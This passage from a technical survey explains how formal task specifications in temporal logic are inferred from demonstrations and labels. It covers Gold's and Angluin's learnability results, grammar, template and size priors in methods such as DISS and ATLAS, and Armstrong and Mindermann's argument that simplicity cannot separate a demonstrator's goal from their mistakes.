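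Suppose a teacher now labels ten distinct traces as acceptable or unacceptable. Each label halves the number of possible specifications, so 2⁵⁴ remain, or about 18 quadrillion. Exactly half of these accept any given unlabeled trace. A learner that treats them all as equally probable therefore gives each of the other 54 traces a 50% chance of being acceptable, however carefully the teacher chose the first ten. With three propositions and five steps there are 32,768 traces, and this learner would need a label for every one to identify the specification.

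### Learning from successes only

Demonstrations are weaker evidence than labels because a demonstrator who always succeeds supplies only positive examples. Ten distinct demonstrations leave 2⁵⁴ specifications, just as ten labels would, but a demonstrator can run out of new traces to show. Suppose the task is G ¬red, to stay off the lava throughout. Only eight of the 64 traces satisfy it, because "red" must be false at each step and only "yellow" can vary. After the demonstrator has shown all eight, 2⁵⁶ specifications still fit. A teacher who also labelled the 56 failures could have reduced them to one.

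The formula "true" accepts every trace, so it fits any set of demonstrations. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, call the problem ill-posed because this formula gives no information about the system that produced the examples. The set containing only the demonstrations fits just as well, so learners that use only positive examples add a preference, such as one for small sets of traces that a short formula can describe.

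People accept this because failures can be hard to collect. Roy and colleagues point out that gathering bad examples from a medical device or a self-driving car might injure patients or pedestrians. And someone who can only run a black-box system gets only the runs it is able to produce.

### Why two formulas can both fit

Two formulas may fit the same demonstrations because they describe the same set of traces. For example, "¬F red" and "G ¬red" both mean that the robot never touches lava. This ambiguity is harmless, but it makes any count of formulas larger than the count of specifications.

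Two formulas may also describe different sets of traces but differ only on traces that cannot occur in the environment. In an example from Roy and Huang, a simulated taxi has to fetch a passenger and take them to a destination. The learner observes whether the passenger is riding in the taxi and whether they have reached the destination. Two candidate goals are F delivered, or "reach the goal", and F(riding ∧ F delivered), or "pick up, then reach the goal". In the simulator, a passenger can arrive only by taxi, so every feasible trace that satisfies one formula also satisfies the other.

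A third formula, G(riding → F delivered), requires that anyone who gets into the taxi is eventually delivered. It differs from the other two on a trace that can occur:

| What happens | Feasible in the simulator? | F delivered | F(riding ∧ F delivered) | G(riding → F delivered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The taxi picks up the passenger and delivers them | Yes | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| The taxi picks up the passenger and never delivers them | Yes | Violated | Violated | Violated |
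| The taxi drives around empty | Yes | Violated | Violated | Satisfied |
| The passenger arrives without the taxi | No | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied |

A demonstrator who does the job properly produces only traces like the one in the first row, which satisfy all three formulas. The third row would distinguish G(riding → F delivered) from the others, but a competent driver has no reason to show it. Ambiguity about feasible traces that nobody has demonstrated can cause harm even in the environment where the learner watched the demonstrations, because a taxi that aims only to satisfy G(riding → F delivered) can do so by never picking anyone up.

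Roy and Huang define the relation between the first two formulas precisely. Two formulas are equivalent relative to an environment E if no trace in L(E), the set of E's feasible traces, satisfies one and violates the other. Formulas that describe the same set are equivalent relative to every environment, but the converse is false. Even a learner that can ask a teacher about any feasible trace can identify the goal only up to this relation, and a learner that merely watches cannot do better.

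An environment can make many formulas equivalent. For instance, if the robot in a simulated office starts on an unmarked tile, any formula that requires it to start on a marked one is equivalent to "false". Roy and Huang counted how many rival formulas were equivalent to the learner's current hypothesis. The average was between 12 and 20 per run when any trace was possible and about 300 in the simulated environments, though the goals also differed between the two settings.

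Conversely, a formula can look informative but be equivalent to "true". *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes an analyst who wants to understand a small program in which two processes share a resource. Given one run of the program, a learning tool may return a formula that requires only that the first process begin at its first line. Every possible run begins there, so giving the tool more runs may not change the formula.

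### What happens when the environment changes

Suppose the taxi moves to a town where passengers can also walk. The trace in the last row of the table, in which the passenger arrives without riding, is now feasible, and it satisfies only one of the two goals. A taxi with the goal F delivered can wait at the kerb while the passenger walks to the destination, but one with the goal F(riding ∧ F delivered) still has to fetch the passenger. No demonstration from the old town could have shown which goal the demonstrator wanted.

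Under this definition, only a newly possible trace can make equivalent formulas stop being equivalent. They remain equivalent if the new environment only removes feasible traces or changes how likely they are. Formulas are more robust than rewards in this respect, since rewards that differ by a redistribution among next states can stop being equivalent after a slight change in the transition probabilities. But people often infer a goal because they expect new traces. If they expected the robot to face only the old situations, they could simply copy the demonstrator.

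### Gold's theorem

Even unlimited demonstrations may not settle which feasible traces satisfy the intended formula. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that, for many concept classes, a learner cannot always identify the right concept from demonstrations, even if it watches forever and the demonstrator leaves nothing out. His theorem is about learning languages, and it interested psychologists because children seem to learn their first language from correct sentences, without anyone telling them which sentences are incorrect.

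Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, explains identification in the limit. A language is any set of finite strings, so a specification counts as a language whose strings are traces. The learner receives an endless sequence of examples from the target set. They can come in any order and may repeat, but every member of the set must appear at least once. After each example, the learner guesses a set from the concept class. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always guesses the right set, though it need not know when it has reached that point. A class is identifiable in the limit if a single learner succeeds on every such sequence for every set in the class.

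Gold's theorem rules this out for any class that contains an endless chain of growing sets,

L₁ ⊂ L₂ ⊂ L₃ ⊂ …,

together with the set L∞ that contains everything in the chain.

Deadlines form a simple chain. Let Lₙ be the goal "recharge by step n", and let traces be finite but of any length. A robot that meets one deadline also meets every later one, so the sets grow with n. Any robot that recharges does so at some step, so L∞ is the goal "recharge eventually", or F yellow.

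No learner can learn every goal in this class, because a teacher can choose examples that defeat it. The teacher shows traces that recharge on the first step until the learner guesses "by step 1", then adds traces that recharge on the second step until the learner guesses "by step 2", and so on, making sure that every trace is eventually shown. If the learner makes the expected guess at every stage, it changes its guess infinitely often. The examples then form a complete presentation of "recharge eventually", but the learner never settles on that goal. If the learner never makes the expected guess at some stage, perhaps because it has already jumped to "eventually", the teacher stays at that stage forever. The learner then never settles on that stage's deadline, which is the correct goal for the examples it is seeing.

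Every deadline can be written as a temporal formula. For example, "recharge by step 3" is "yellow, or next (yellow, or next yellow)". The theorem therefore applies to the class of all temporal formulas on finite traces, and Roy and colleagues note that it also covers finite automata. *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics* (Alves, 2021) gives the usual textbook version, in which a class is unlearnable if it contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language.

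Johnson wrote the paper because cognitive scientists kept misreading the theorem. Whether a class of languages can be learned depends on how its languages relate to one another, not on how complex each one is, as some had thought. Any single language is trivial to learn, because the learner can always guess that language. Even an infinite class is easy to learn if no two of its languages share a sentence, because one example identifies the language. The theorem also applies to all learners, including those that prefer short formulas or small sets, though others had thought it applied only to learners without biases. For the class of goals considered here, such a preference can only change which goals the learner fails to learn.

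The theorem does not apply to a learner with the two-level demonstrator model. That model specifies how often each trace should appear, so the learner can count a missing trace as evidence against a formula. Gold's setting guarantees only that every acceptable trace will appear eventually, so the learner can never infer anything from a trace's absence.

### Angluin's condition and finite concept classes

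Some classes are learnable from positive examples, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) restates the result for modern readers. Every set L in the class must have a tell-tale, which is a finite set of examples T from L such that no set L′ in the class satisfies

T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

No candidate smaller than L accounts for all the examples in the tell-tale T, so the learner can safely guess L after seeing T. If L is too small, some later example will fall outside it. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that no positive example could reveal that L is too large, and that the tell-tale protects the learner from this error.

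In the class of deadlines, one trace in which the robot first recharges at step 5 is a tell-tale for "recharge by step 5", because all the smaller sets have earlier deadlines and exclude it. "Recharge eventually" has no tell-tale, because if the latest first recharge in any finite collection of demonstrations is at step n, then "recharge by step n" is a smaller set that contains them all.

A class is identifiable in the limit only if it meets Angluin's condition. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) adds that a learning algorithm must also have a way to generate the tell-tales that the condition requires to exist. The class of all regular languages, those that finite automata recognise, does not meet Angluin's condition.

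Every finite class has a tell-tale for each member L. For each candidate that is a proper subset of L, the tell-tale includes one trace that is in L but not in that candidate, so a class with N members needs at most N − 1 traces per tell-tale. A finite list of propositions yields only finitely many formulas up to a given size, so Gold's theorem does not apply once formula size is bounded.

A size limit helps only if the true goal lies within it. Suppose the limit cuts the class of deadlines down to 21 goals, "recharge by step 1" to "recharge by step 20" and "recharge eventually". A learner can identify any of these by guessing the earliest deadline that every demonstration has met, or "eventually" if some demonstration has missed all twenty. If the demonstrator's real deadline is step 25, a single demonstration that first recharges at step 23 makes the learner settle on "eventually". Every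 later demonstration will be consistent with that guess, so the learner will never correct it. A robot that follows the learned formula may put off recharging until step 500.

A class doesn't have to be finite to be learnable. Shinohara, in *Inductive Inference from Positive Data Is Powerful*, considers a kind of logic program that can define every language in the very broad family of context-sensitive languages. Limiting the number of axioms in the program makes the languages learnable from positive examples. Another option is to allow the learner more than one guess. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) generalises Angluin's condition to learners that give several guesses at once. For the full class of deadlines, it is enough to guess both the latest deadline that the demonstrations require and "eventually", though someone then has to choose between the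 two on other grounds.

### How much a size bound helps in practice

Identification in the limit is a weak guarantee. The 2⁶⁴ specifications for three-step traces form a finite class, so they are also learnable in this sense. The learner can guess the set of traces it has seen so far, and it will be right once every acceptable trace has appeared. This is memorisation, and until then the learner wrongly rejects at least one acceptable trace. In the class of 21 goals, one demonstration can be enough, because restricting the class to those goals has already ruled out nearly every other specification.

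Limiting formulas to a realistic size still leaves millions of them. Roy and Huang measure the size of a formula by counting its operators and propositions, so G(pickup → F deliver) has size 5. With three propositions and a maximum size of 8, their program generated up to 5.1 million formulas. In a trial run with a maximum size of 9, it generated 31.4 million. Ten traces can be labeled in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so at least one labeling must fit about 5,000 of the 5.1 million formulas. Many of these will describe the same set of traces in different notation, but ten traces are clearly too few to guarantee a unique answer.

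Gold's set-up also assumes that every acceptable trace will appear, and a driver who sticks to one good route violates that assumption. If the class contains both the driver's real goal and a narrower one that fits the route, the tell-tale for the real goal may never appear. A finite class does not help, because the demonstrations lack the evidence whatever method the learner uses.

### Adding failures

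Negative examples remove Gold's obstacle. The learner can list all temporal formulas, shorter ones first, and always guess the first one that agrees with every label so far. Johnson describes this strategy, which Gold called identification by enumeration. Any wrong formula listed before the right one must misclassify some trace, and the learner rules the formula out when that trace's label arrives. With positive examples alone, the learner could never rule out a formula that accepts every trace the right one accepts, plus others.

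But this only works in the limit. With a handful of labels, the guess depends heavily on the order of the list, because there is always a formula that fits. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) show how to construct one for any positive and negative examples, provided no trace appears in both groups. For each pair of a positive and a negative example, they describe what the positive one does at the first step where the two differ, using "next" to count the steps. They join these descriptions with "and" for each positive example, then join the results with "or". The resulting formula accepts all the positive examples and rejects all the negative ones. With no negative examples, there are no differences to describe, so the formula is "true".

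Zhang and colleagues have an example that shows how badly this formula can generalise. A robot moves between regions A, B and R, and R is dangerous. In the acceptable trace it starts in A, moves to B and stays there. In the unacceptable one it starts in B, moves to R and never leaves. These traces already differ at the first step, so the construction gives the formula A, "start in region A". Suppose we add a second unacceptable trace, in which the robot starts in A, then moves to R and stays there. It first differs from the acceptable trace at the second step, so the formula becomes

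A ∧ X B,

"start in A and be in B at the next step".

This formula classifies all three traces correctly, but it also rejects a robot that stays safely in B from the beginning and accepts one that goes from A to B and then gets stuck in R for good. More examples would make the formula longer but not necessarily closer to the rule the developer had in mind, since it records only the first difference between each pair of traces. Neider and Gavran consider such a formula a clear case of overfitting and look for a smallest consistent formula instead. On the first two traces, however, the construction already gives a smallest consistent formula, the single proposition A.

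## How do grammars, templates and size limits pick one formula?

Neider and Gavran's construction finds a formula for any labelled traces that don't contradict each other, but thousands of other formulas usually fit the same traces. A learning program returns one of them because its designer limited which formulas it considers and ranked the rest. Both choices are priors. A few programs use explicit probabilities for them, but most use a grammar, a template or a length limit, whose assumptions about the demonstrator's goal take some work to identify.

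### The grammar behind the drying rule

When Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues recovered the drying rule from five demonstrations, their 930 candidates came from a small grammar:

| Symbol | What may replace it |
|---|---|
| φ (the whole formula) | H ψ, or P ψ |
| ψ | β, or β → β |
| β | α, or α ∧ α, or α S α |
| α | a colour, or ¬ followed by a colour |
| colour | yellow, red, brown or blue |

To build a formula, one starts with φ and replaces symbols until only colours and operators remain. One possible result is H(red → (¬brown S blue)), which requires the robot to be wet whenever it is on lava. The researchers chose the grammar partly because it generates interesting wrong answers like this one.

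The grammar requires every goal to be a rule that holds at all steps or a condition that holds at some step, with at most one implication and at most two colours on each side of it. It has no "next" operator, so a formula cannot express a deadline, and four mentions of colours are too few to describe a route.

The robot also started with the formula H ¬red ∧ P yellow (avoid lava and reach a recharge tile). Each candidate added one requirement to this formula, so the robot only had to learn that requirement from the demonstrations.

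The printed grammar doesn't allow "P blue" inside an implication, so it can't produce the drying rule as the paper reports it, H((yellow ∧ P blue) → (¬blue S brown)). It can produce H((¬brown S blue) → ¬yellow). Under this formula, a robot that has been in water and hasn't touched a drying tile since is not on a recharge tile. The two formulas agree on this grid because each tile has only one colour.

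### Why the strictest formula wins

Suppose all five demonstrations satisfy two formulas, one with a chance rate c of 0.1 and the other with a chance rate of 0.01. The score, 5 ln(1/c), is 11.5 for the first and 23.0 for the second. This difference corresponds to odds of 100,000 to 1 in favor of the second, stricter formula.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove in general that if one specification is a subset of another, and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the smaller one scores at least as high. They use this result to speed up the search. Their program works out in advance which candidates imply which others, starts with the strictest, and skips any formula that accepts no more demonstrations than one of its immediate stricter neighbours. It computed chance rates for only 172 formulas, about 18% of the class, and finished in about 95 seconds.

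By the same theorem, without a grammar the highest-scoring specification would be the list of demonstrations itself, and a robot that took any other route would fail it. A robot with four possible moves and ten steps has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible routes, all equally likely under random action if moves never fail. A specification that allows only the five demonstrated routes has a chance rate of 5 in 1,048,576 and scores 61.3. Adding any other route would raise the chance rate and lower the score, and dropping one of the five would also lower the score.

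The grammar cannot express the list, so the method could not choose it in the experiment. The demonstrations and the score picked the right rule from hundreds of wrong ones, but the generalisation to new routes came from the grammar. A richer grammar would not have been safer. The method treats all candidates as equally probable beforehand, with no penalty for length, so each formula added to the class is another chance for it to choose something stricter.

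### Templates with blanks to fill

A template fixes the shape of the goal and leaves only some blanks for the learner. Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, build every candidate by joining clauses of three kinds with "and":

- G τ: some fact τ always holds, such as "the robot is clear of this threat".
- π → F ω: if the condition π for a subtask holds, the robot eventually completes that subtask, ω.
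- π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁): if the condition for the first subtask holds, the robot does not complete the second before the first.

Their original method learns only from successes. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) extends it to learn from labelled failures as well. In both versions, the designer supplies the propositions, lists the facts that might always have to hold, and lists the subtasks with their conditions. The learner selects which clauses to include in the formula.

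The prior includes each "always" clause and each "eventually" clause with probability 0.8. For the order of the subtasks, Shah and colleagues try three priors. Prior 1 puts all the subtasks in one sequence and treats every sequence as equally likely. Prior 2 shuffles the subtasks and randomly cuts them into separate chains, so that order matters only within a chain. Prior 3 builds a set of trees in which each subtask must come before all its descendants, and it tends to produce longer chains than prior 2. For eight subtasks, the three priors cover 40,320, 394,353 and 4,782,969 possible orderings, respectively. None of them can express that two subtasks must both come before a third but can be done in either order.

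Shah and colleagues score a formula against a successful demonstration by counting the formula's clauses. If the demonstration satisfies a formula with n clauses, the likelihood is proportional to 2ⁿ, and if it violates the formula, the likelihood is tiny. This amounts to assuming that random behaviour satisfies each clause half the time, independently of the others, and so satisfies the whole formula with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The method needs no model of the environment, but a clause that is almost impossible to violate raises the likelihood as much as one that is hard to satisfy.

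Suppose all ten demonstrations satisfy an "always" or "eventually" clause. The prior odds in favour of including the clause are 4 to 1, and the demonstrations multiply those odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The learner therefore assigns odds of about 4,000 to 1 that the clause belongs to the goal, even if no demonstrator thought about it.

Shah and colleagues compared their clause-counting likelihood, which favors strict formulas, with one that gives every satisfied formula the same value. In their simulation, an agent had to visit four points in a fixed order and avoid five threats. The clause-counting learner was better at recovering the full specification, while the other put more probability on simple formulas that captured little of the task.

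The choice of ordering prior also affected the results. In the same simulation, prior 3 came closer to the truth when there were few demonstrations. With more demonstrations, prior 2 recovered the exact specification, but prior 3 had not done so after 30. In a second simulation, only three of the five points had a required order. Prior 1 could not express that goal, so the researchers used only priors 2 and 3. Both had the true formula among their top five candidates after ten or more demonstrations.

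They then asked six people to set a dinner table and recorded 71 demonstrations with motion capture. The true rules were to keep one's wrists away from a centrepiece, to put down each piece the meal required, and to place the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. With prior 2, the true formula was always among the top five candidates. With prior 3 and all 71 demonstrations, the top candidate added a rule that the fork must go down before the spoon. The demonstrators did this out of habit, with only four exceptions. A learner that tolerates occasional mistakes can't distinguish such a habit from a rule that people broke four times.

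Labelled failures do not completely remove such extra clauses. Shah and colleagues simulated 24 air-combat exercises, and an expert judged whether each one met three objectives. One objective was to lose no more than 25% of the friendly aircraft. The learned formula included that limit, but also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and 75% of the enemy aircraft to be shot down. Neither was necessary for the objective, but both had often happened in the exercises that met it.

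The templates still did better than recurrent neural networks on exercises held out from training. With prior 2, the templates' F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) were between 0.67 and 0.88 for the three objectives, while the networks' scores were between 0.48 and 0.53. A strong prior was a big advantage because each model had only 18 exercises to train on.

### The smallest formula

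Neider and Gavran wanted to do without templates. Their program looks for a formula of size 1 that classifies all the traces correctly, then one of size 2, and so on, stopping at the first success. The size is the number of distinct subformulas, so G ¬red has size 3, for "red", "¬red" and the whole formula. At each size, the program translates the search into a large propositional formula and runs a SAT solver, which looks for truth values that make the propositional formula true.

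They justify preferring small formulas by saying that people can read them more easily. Readability is a good reason if an engineer wants to understand a bug, but it doesn't make a small formula more likely to be what a demonstrator had in mind.

In Zhang and colleagues' robot example, the acceptable trace goes from A to B and stays there, and the unacceptable one goes from B to the dangerous region R and never leaves. Suppose we again add a second unacceptable trace, which is not in their example, where the robot starts in A and then gets stuck in R. The smallest formula that fits all three traces is X B, "be in B at the second step". The developer's rule was that the robot must not get stuck in R, written G F ¬R, which has size 4.

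Suppose the developer adds an acceptable trace in which the robot waits in A for one extra step before it moves to B. This rules out X B, and now at least six formulas of size 3 tie for the smallest:

| Formula | Meaning | Could the robot get stuck in R? |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬R | It is never in R | No |
| X ¬R | It is not in R at the second step | Yes |
| X X B | It is in B at the third step | Yes |
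| X F B | It is in B at some point after the first step | Yes |
| G F B | It always comes back to B | No |
| F G B | It eventually stays in B for good | No |

No two of these formulas mean the same thing, and none is the developer's rule, which allows the robot to pass through R. According to Neider and Gavran, such ties can occur. They impose no preference among the smallest formulas, leaving that to future work, and their program returns whichever one the solver finds first. A user can at least reveal the tie by asking for more solutions.

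The search for a smallest formula often ran out of time on samples of more than about 2,000 traces. For larger samples, Neider and Gavran run it on small subsets and combine the resulting formulas in a decision tree. This change was meant only to save time, but it also changes the prior because the method no longer guarantees a smallest formula. In their tests, about 70% of the new method's formulas were as small as the original's, and a few were four times as large.

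### The strictest formula below a size limit

When all the examples are successes, a preference for small formulas selects "true", which accepts every trace, and a preference for small sets of traces selects a formula that just lists the demonstrations. Roy and colleagues combine the two preferences, following an idea that Avellaneda and Petrenko had applied to automata. The user chooses a maximum size n. Among the formulas of at most that size that accept every demonstration, the learner looks for one such that no other accepts a proper subset of its traces.

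The size limit n can change what the learner concludes the robot is supposed to do. Take again the class that contains only the recharging deadlines and "recharge eventually", and suppose the slowest demonstration first recharges at step 3. "Recharge eventually", or F yellow, has size 2. "Recharge by step 3", or yellow ∨ X(yellow ∨ X yellow), has size 5. With a limit of 4, the learner concludes that the robot has no deadline, but with a limit of 5 and the same demonstrations, it concludes that the robot must recharge by step 3.

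Even after the user has chosen n, there may be several answers. Two sets of traces can overlap without either containing the other, and then both can be minimal. Roy and colleagues return one of them and don't specify a preference.

The experiments compared two versions of the method on 12 common patterns, such as "a₀ never happens" and "once a₁ happens, a₀ holds from then on". Each test had 10,000 successful traces of length 10 and a size limit of 10. One version found a formula at least as strict as the true one in five cases, and the other did so in three. In the remaining cases, the learned formula accepted some traces that the true formula rejects, despite the preference for strictness. The more successful version used a shortcut that made it faster but removed the guarantee of a minimal answer.

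The method needs no model of the system that produced the traces, but without one, a learner can't separate what the system aims for from what always happens anyway. Roy and colleagues learned a formula from simulated drone flights in which a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll. This may be a fact about how the drone turns, unrelated to its task. The formula would get a score of zero under Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' method if random flying also satisfied it every time.

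### Trading length against fit

A learner can subtract a penalty for length from a formula's score instead of setting a hard limit, so that a longer formula wins only if it explains the demonstrations sufficiently better. In the example of the five ten-step routes, there are four moves to choose from, so each step written out adds ln 4 to the penalty, measured in the same logarithmic units as the score. Listing all fifty steps gives a penalty of 69.3. The list of routes scored 61.3, so it now falls 8 points behind "true", which scores zero and has almost no penalty. A rule with a chance rate of 0.01 scored 23.0 and will win if its penalty is much smaller than that.

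Like the grammar, a length penalty therefore keeps inference from memorising the demonstrations. A grammar with 930 equally probable formulas is equivalent to a penalty of ln 930, or about 6.8, on each of them and an infinite penalty on every other formula.

Vazquez-Chanlatte's *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, or DISS, applies this idea to finite automata. It tries to minimise

U(φ) = size(φ) + θ × surprise(φ).

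The size is the number of bits needed to encode the automaton, which depends mostly on how many transitions connect different states. The surprise is the negative natural log of the probability that a maximum causal entropy demonstrator with goal φ would produce the demonstrations. The weight θ determines how much extra structure an improvement in fit can justify. In the experiments, θ was 1, which is a convention, particularly since the size is in bits and the surprise uses natural logs.

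There are infinitely many automata, so the program can't try them all. It searches by inventing labelled examples:

1. It picks a small automaton that agrees with all the labels invented so far. At the start there are none.
2. It calculates how someone with that goal would act and looks for a point where the demonstrator did something surprising.
3. It generates a path that branches off there and reverses the path's label. For example, if the demonstrator passed up a path that would have achieved the candidate goal, the program guesses that this path is really a failure.
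4. It adds the new label and returns to the first step. It keeps the change if U falls and sometimes if U rises, to avoid getting stuck. Every ten rounds it goes back to one of the best sets of labels so far.

In the test, a robot on an 8 × 8 grid slips into water, detours to a drying tile, and then heads for a recharge tile. The detour would be surprising if the goal were only to avoid lava and recharge. DISS therefore labels the direct route a failure, and some of the small automata consistent with that label require drying off.

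From this one unfinished demonstration, DISS found a highly probable automaton in fewer than six rounds, but it had already been given the rules that the robot must avoid lava and recharge. In a second test, DISS was given two complete demonstrations but not those rules. It again learned that the robot must dry off between water and recharging, and also that touching lava means permanent failure. In both tests, it found better automata than a program that listed automata in order of size.

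Besides penalizing length, the researchers introduced another prior by deleting plain tiles from the labelled examples and merging repeated colours into one, which favours automata that do not count steps. The learned automata still differed from the true one in some of the sequences they accepted. Many of those sequences made no difference within the 15 steps the planner looked ahead, and several automata had the same value of U. The paper calls this a fundamental limitation of demonstrations. If two goals lead to nearly the same behaviour, only a strong prior or other information can distinguish them.

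*Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) scores each formula separately on how well it explains the demonstrations and how complex it is, so it doesn't need a weight like θ. It measures how badly a trace violates a formula by the smallest number of steps one would have to delete to make the trace satisfy it, with later steps counting for less. One step on lava therefore violates G ¬red much less than ten steps do. A formula explains the demonstrations well if they violate it much less than random behaviour would. Its complexity is the number of symbols in it. The program keeps every formula that no other formula beats on both measures, and a person makes the final choice.

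One version of the measure is based only on the states the demonstrator reached. The other is based on how well the demonstrator's choices of action would do on average, so a good attempt with bad luck still counts in favour of the formula.

This approach still uses a template, because the program searched only formulas that begin with G. It was also slow. In a cleaning task with 77 states and five actions, it took more than five hours when it evaluated only states and about nine hours when it evaluated actions.

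### Constraints that the user writes

Zhang and colleagues' tool, ATLAS, lets the user state the preferences directly, as logical constraints on the formula's structure and goals such as "use these propositions as often as possible". It finds the formula that best meets these goals among those that fit the examples.

Their main example is the analyst's program, in which two processes share a resource and the smallest formula states only that the first process begins at its first line. A template of the form G φ doesn't help much, because a learner can fill the blank with another temporal formula and return the claim that the first process keeps coming back to its first line. The analyst then forbids temporal operators inside φ and asks the tool to mention the two critical sections, the parts of the code that use the resource, as often as possible. The result is

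G ¬(cs₀ ∧ cs₁),

"the two processes are never in their critical sections at the same time". This is the property that such programs exist to guarantee.

But the analyst had to know that the property was a safety rule about the critical sections. Once the analyst has written this down, the examples have little left to determine. The same is true of the tool's repair mode, which starts from an existing formula and changes it as little as possible. Given a rule that a robot arm must reach a green region and avoid a red one, and labelled traces about a blue region, the tool kept the old rule and added F blue.

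ATLAS makes the prior explicit, though no weaker, so other people can read the constraints and object to them. It can also list several solutions in order of size. For a model of a voting machine, this produced two safety rules. One was that someone can select a candidate only while a voter is in the booth. The other restricted when an election official could be in the booth, and it captured a stronger requirement that experts had left implicit. A program that stopped at the first solution could have missed the second rule.

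### Simplicity depends on the notation

A preference for short formulas requires a list of basic operators, and different lists give different results. Suppose a robot stays on a path, a, until it reaches its charger, b. Its behaviour satisfies both F b, "eventually reach the charger", and a U b, "stay on the path until you reach the charger". F b is shorter if "eventually" is a basic operator. One can also define F b as "true U b", and then the two formulas have the same size. If "true" is not basic either, one has to write it as something like b ∨ ¬b, and F b becomes the longer of the two:

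| Formula | Size if F and G are basic | Size if one writes F and G with "until" and "true" | Size if one also writes out "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| F b | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| a U b | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G b | 2 | 5 | 5 |

A learner that returns the smallest formula would thus return one that allows the robot to leave the path under the first convention, and one that forbids leaving it under the third. Neider and Gavran define F and G using "until" when they introduce the logic, but their program counts each as a single operator.

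The choice of formula also depends on how size is counted. Zhang and colleagues compare F p ∨ F G p with F G p ∨ F G p. The second formula has seven symbols to the first's six, but only four distinct subformulas to the first's five, because its repeated half counts once. A program that measures size by distinct subformulas will choose the second, so ATLAS has an option to turn off this kind of sharing.

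Using automata instead of formulas changes which goals count as simple again. A two-state automaton can check that a robot enters water an even number of times, so this is one of the simplest possible goals for a learner such as DISS, although no formula in the temporal logic used here can express it.

### The vocabulary is also a prior

Someone has to choose which yes-or-no facts the learner observes before any of these preferences can apply. Suppose one learner observes "red" and "yellow", and another observes "red" and "same", where "same" is true when red and yellow are both true or both false. They have the same information, because each can work out what the other observes. For the first learner, "eventually yellow" has size 2 and "eventually same" has size 6, because the learner must write "same" as (red → yellow) ∧ (yellow → red). For the second learner, the sizes are reversed. Most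 people find the first vocabulary more natural, but the demonstrations give no reason to prefer it.

The effect is just as large with ordinary propositions. If the recharging robot could sense directly whether it was wet, the drying rule would be H ¬(yellow ∧ wet), which has size 5. When it can sense only tile colours, the version the grammar can produce has size 8. If the robot could not tell a drying tile from a plain one, no formula could express the rule, however many demonstrations there were.

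Shah and colleagues consider it an advantage that propositions reduce complicated recordings to a few relevant facts. In the dinner-table task, the researchers defined what it means for a fork to be in its place, so the learner did not have to discover this from motion-capture data. In the air-combat exercises, experts helped choose the propositions, three of which recorded whether friendly losses had reached 25%, 50% or 75%. One objective was to keep those losses to 25% at most. The vocabulary already contained most of that rule, and the learner only had to select the right proposition. If the thresholds had been 20% and 40%, no combination of the templates could have expressed the 25% limit.

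## Can a demonstrator's goal be separated from the demonstrator's mistakes?

Suppose someone steers a wet robot straight onto the charger. They may not mind if the robot charges wet, or they may have meant to dry it first and forgotten. A learner can choose between these explanations only if it has some idea of how the demonstrator makes mistakes. So far someone has always supplied that idea in advance, as the demonstrator model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the learner has to infer the demonstrator model along with the goal. Their theorems are about rewards, but the reasoning carries over to formulas fairly directly.

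### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R takes values between −1 and 1. The planner p maps any reward function to a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. To set aside questions of sampling, they assume that the learner knows π and the environment exactly.

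Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Without an assumption about the planner, then, behaviour doesn't restrict the reward at all. For example, someone who walks to the kitchen and eats may want to eat, or may want to be in the garden but plan very badly.

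Watching the person in more environments helps only when the planner is known. An unknown planner could specify what the person does in every environment, so a record from many environments is just a longer policy for it to return. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

A robot that acts without knowing the reward may do badly. The regret of a policy is the expected return it loses compared with the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues that whatever policy the robot follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward. The half comes from pairing a reward R with its negative. Suppose under R the best policy returns V_max, the worst returns V_min, and the robot's policy returns V. The robot loses V_max − V if R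 is the true reward, and V − V_min if −R is. These losses add up to V_max − V_min, so one of them is at least half of that gap. The theorem follows if we choose the R with the largest gap.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

No-free-lunch results like this usually stop being a problem once the learner prefers simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this one persists. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it in some chosen programming language. Then they construct three pairs that fit any policy π but explain nothing, which they call degenerate:

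- The indifferent planner returns π whatever the reward is. Its partner is the reward that is zero everywhere, so the person wants nothing.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its partner pays 1 for the action that π takes and 0 for any other, so the person wants to do exactly what they do.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its partner is the negative of the greedy planner's reward, so the person gets everything wrong.

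Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair gives π, so a short addition turns a program for the pair into a program for π. Another short addition turns a program for π into a program for any of the three degenerate pairs. The shortest program for each degenerate pair is therefore never much longer than the shortest program for the simplest compatible pair.

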